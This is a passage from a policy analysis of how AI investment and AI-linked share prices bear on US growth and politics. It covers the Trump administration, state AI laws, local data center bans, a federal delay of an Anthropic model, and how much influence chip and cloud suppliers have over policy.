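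| AI investment in the following year | Effect on growth before imports | Effect after imports |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by another $300 billion | about +1.0 percentage points | about +0.3 |
| Stays at $700 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Falls to $500 billion | about −0.6 | about −0.2 |

In this example, a slowdown that only stopped the increase would therefore reduce growth by about 0.3 points, which could be painful in a weak year but would not cause a recession by itself.

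Share prices may worry officials more. In autumn 2025 JPMorgan estimated that 30 companies linked to AI accounted for about 44% of the S&P 500's value. It also calculated that their rising share prices had made American households more than $5 trillion richer in a year, and that households were spending about $180 billion more a year as a result. That is between three and four cents for each dollar gained. If the same ratio held in reverse, the $10 trillion to $14 trillion fall in Hepp's stress test would reduce spending by $360 billion to $500 billion, or 1.2% to 1.6% of GDP. Lower imports would offset only a small part of that, because households spend most of their money on things produced at home.

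Few slowdowns would cause such a large fall. The lab leaders' call for a slowdown in September pushed down chip stocks, but most stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day. The Federal Reserve could also respond to weaker spending by cutting interest rates, and a pause in construction would free electricity, builders and credit for other uses. These offsets would take time, though, and an official facing an election might not want to wait for them.

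Trump's comments suggest he cares about both investment and share prices. He told Huang that data centers "make states wealthy", and in November 2025 he called stock-market gains "amazing", according to Fortune (2025). The same article cites the consultancy Oxford Economics, which thought AI investment had offset the uncertainty caused partly by Trump's tariffs. If so, Trump has more reason to protect AI investment, because it supports growth that his other policies hold back.

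Economic dependence can also turn officials against the industry. HR NEWS reports that in October 2026 progressive members of the House introduced a resolution against any bailout for AI companies if the boom ends badly. Lindblom's reasoning about blame applies to electricity bills as well as jobs. If data centers raise household bills, voters may punish the officials who allowed them.

### Measures the industry failed to stop

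In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that much of the industry wanted. Congress left a similar measure out of its defence bill that December, and Trump turned to an executive order instead. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the companies had "lost" this fight badly but that very little else had changed, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, citing the Financial Times.

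States kept the power to regulate AI, and some have used it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Anthropic supported it and some industry groups opposed it. New York passed a similar law, sponsored by Bores, a few months later. Neither law limits how much computing power a lab may use, so they cost the suppliers almost nothing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta objected. It would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm.

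Limits on data center construction cost suppliers more. A Texas law adopted in June 2025 requires new data centers and other very large electricity users to cut their use in grid emergencies. That August, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centers for a year, and the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon. The Tucson developer then pursued the same site without having the city annex it. A local ban can stop a project with little effect on the industry's total growth, as long as other places want the tax revenue. If many states adopted such bans at once, developers would have fewer places to build.

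In June 2026 the federal government also delayed a model, Anthropic's Fable, using export controls to stop its release because of cybersecurity concerns. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) lists the rules for such releases among the main subjects of lobbying afterwards. The case shows that an administration hostile to general limits was willing to slow a particular lab. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst quoted by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, compared such decisions to letters sent to one company instead of rules for all. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, but a delay to one model costs them little, so the case doesn't show how hard they would fight a wider slowdown.

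### Would policy differ without the suppliers?

The American government had reasons to favour fast AI development that didn't depend on Nvidia or Microsoft. Many officials believe China would gain a military and economic lead if American labs slowed down. Trump also likes large construction projects and dislikes regulation. If the suppliers, the president and the officials worried about China all want the same thing, no one can tell from the resulting policy which of them caused it.

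Suppliers' influence is easier to judge on issues where parts of the government disagree with them. Rivalry with China was a reason to keep the H200 out of Chinese data centers, but Nvidia wanted to sell the chip there and largely won. Most of the industry and Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress refused. Suppliers thus seem to have had the most influence where one official could decide and few voters were paying attention, and less where many legislators had to vote on something the public disliked.

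In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Federal policy has favoured speed much more than the public does. The suppliers' influence could explain part of the gap, but so could the fact that people can support a rule in a poll without choosing a candidate because of it.

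Trump's position in September 2026 would probably have been much the same without suppliers' lobbying or donations, because he would still have cared about China and the stock market. Such deliberate influence would matter more under a president who wanted a slowdown and had to get it through Congress. Forty-one of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, so suppliers would not need to persuade a majority. While Trump is president, suppliers can rely on his veto. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could pass a limit on data centers or training, but overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers.
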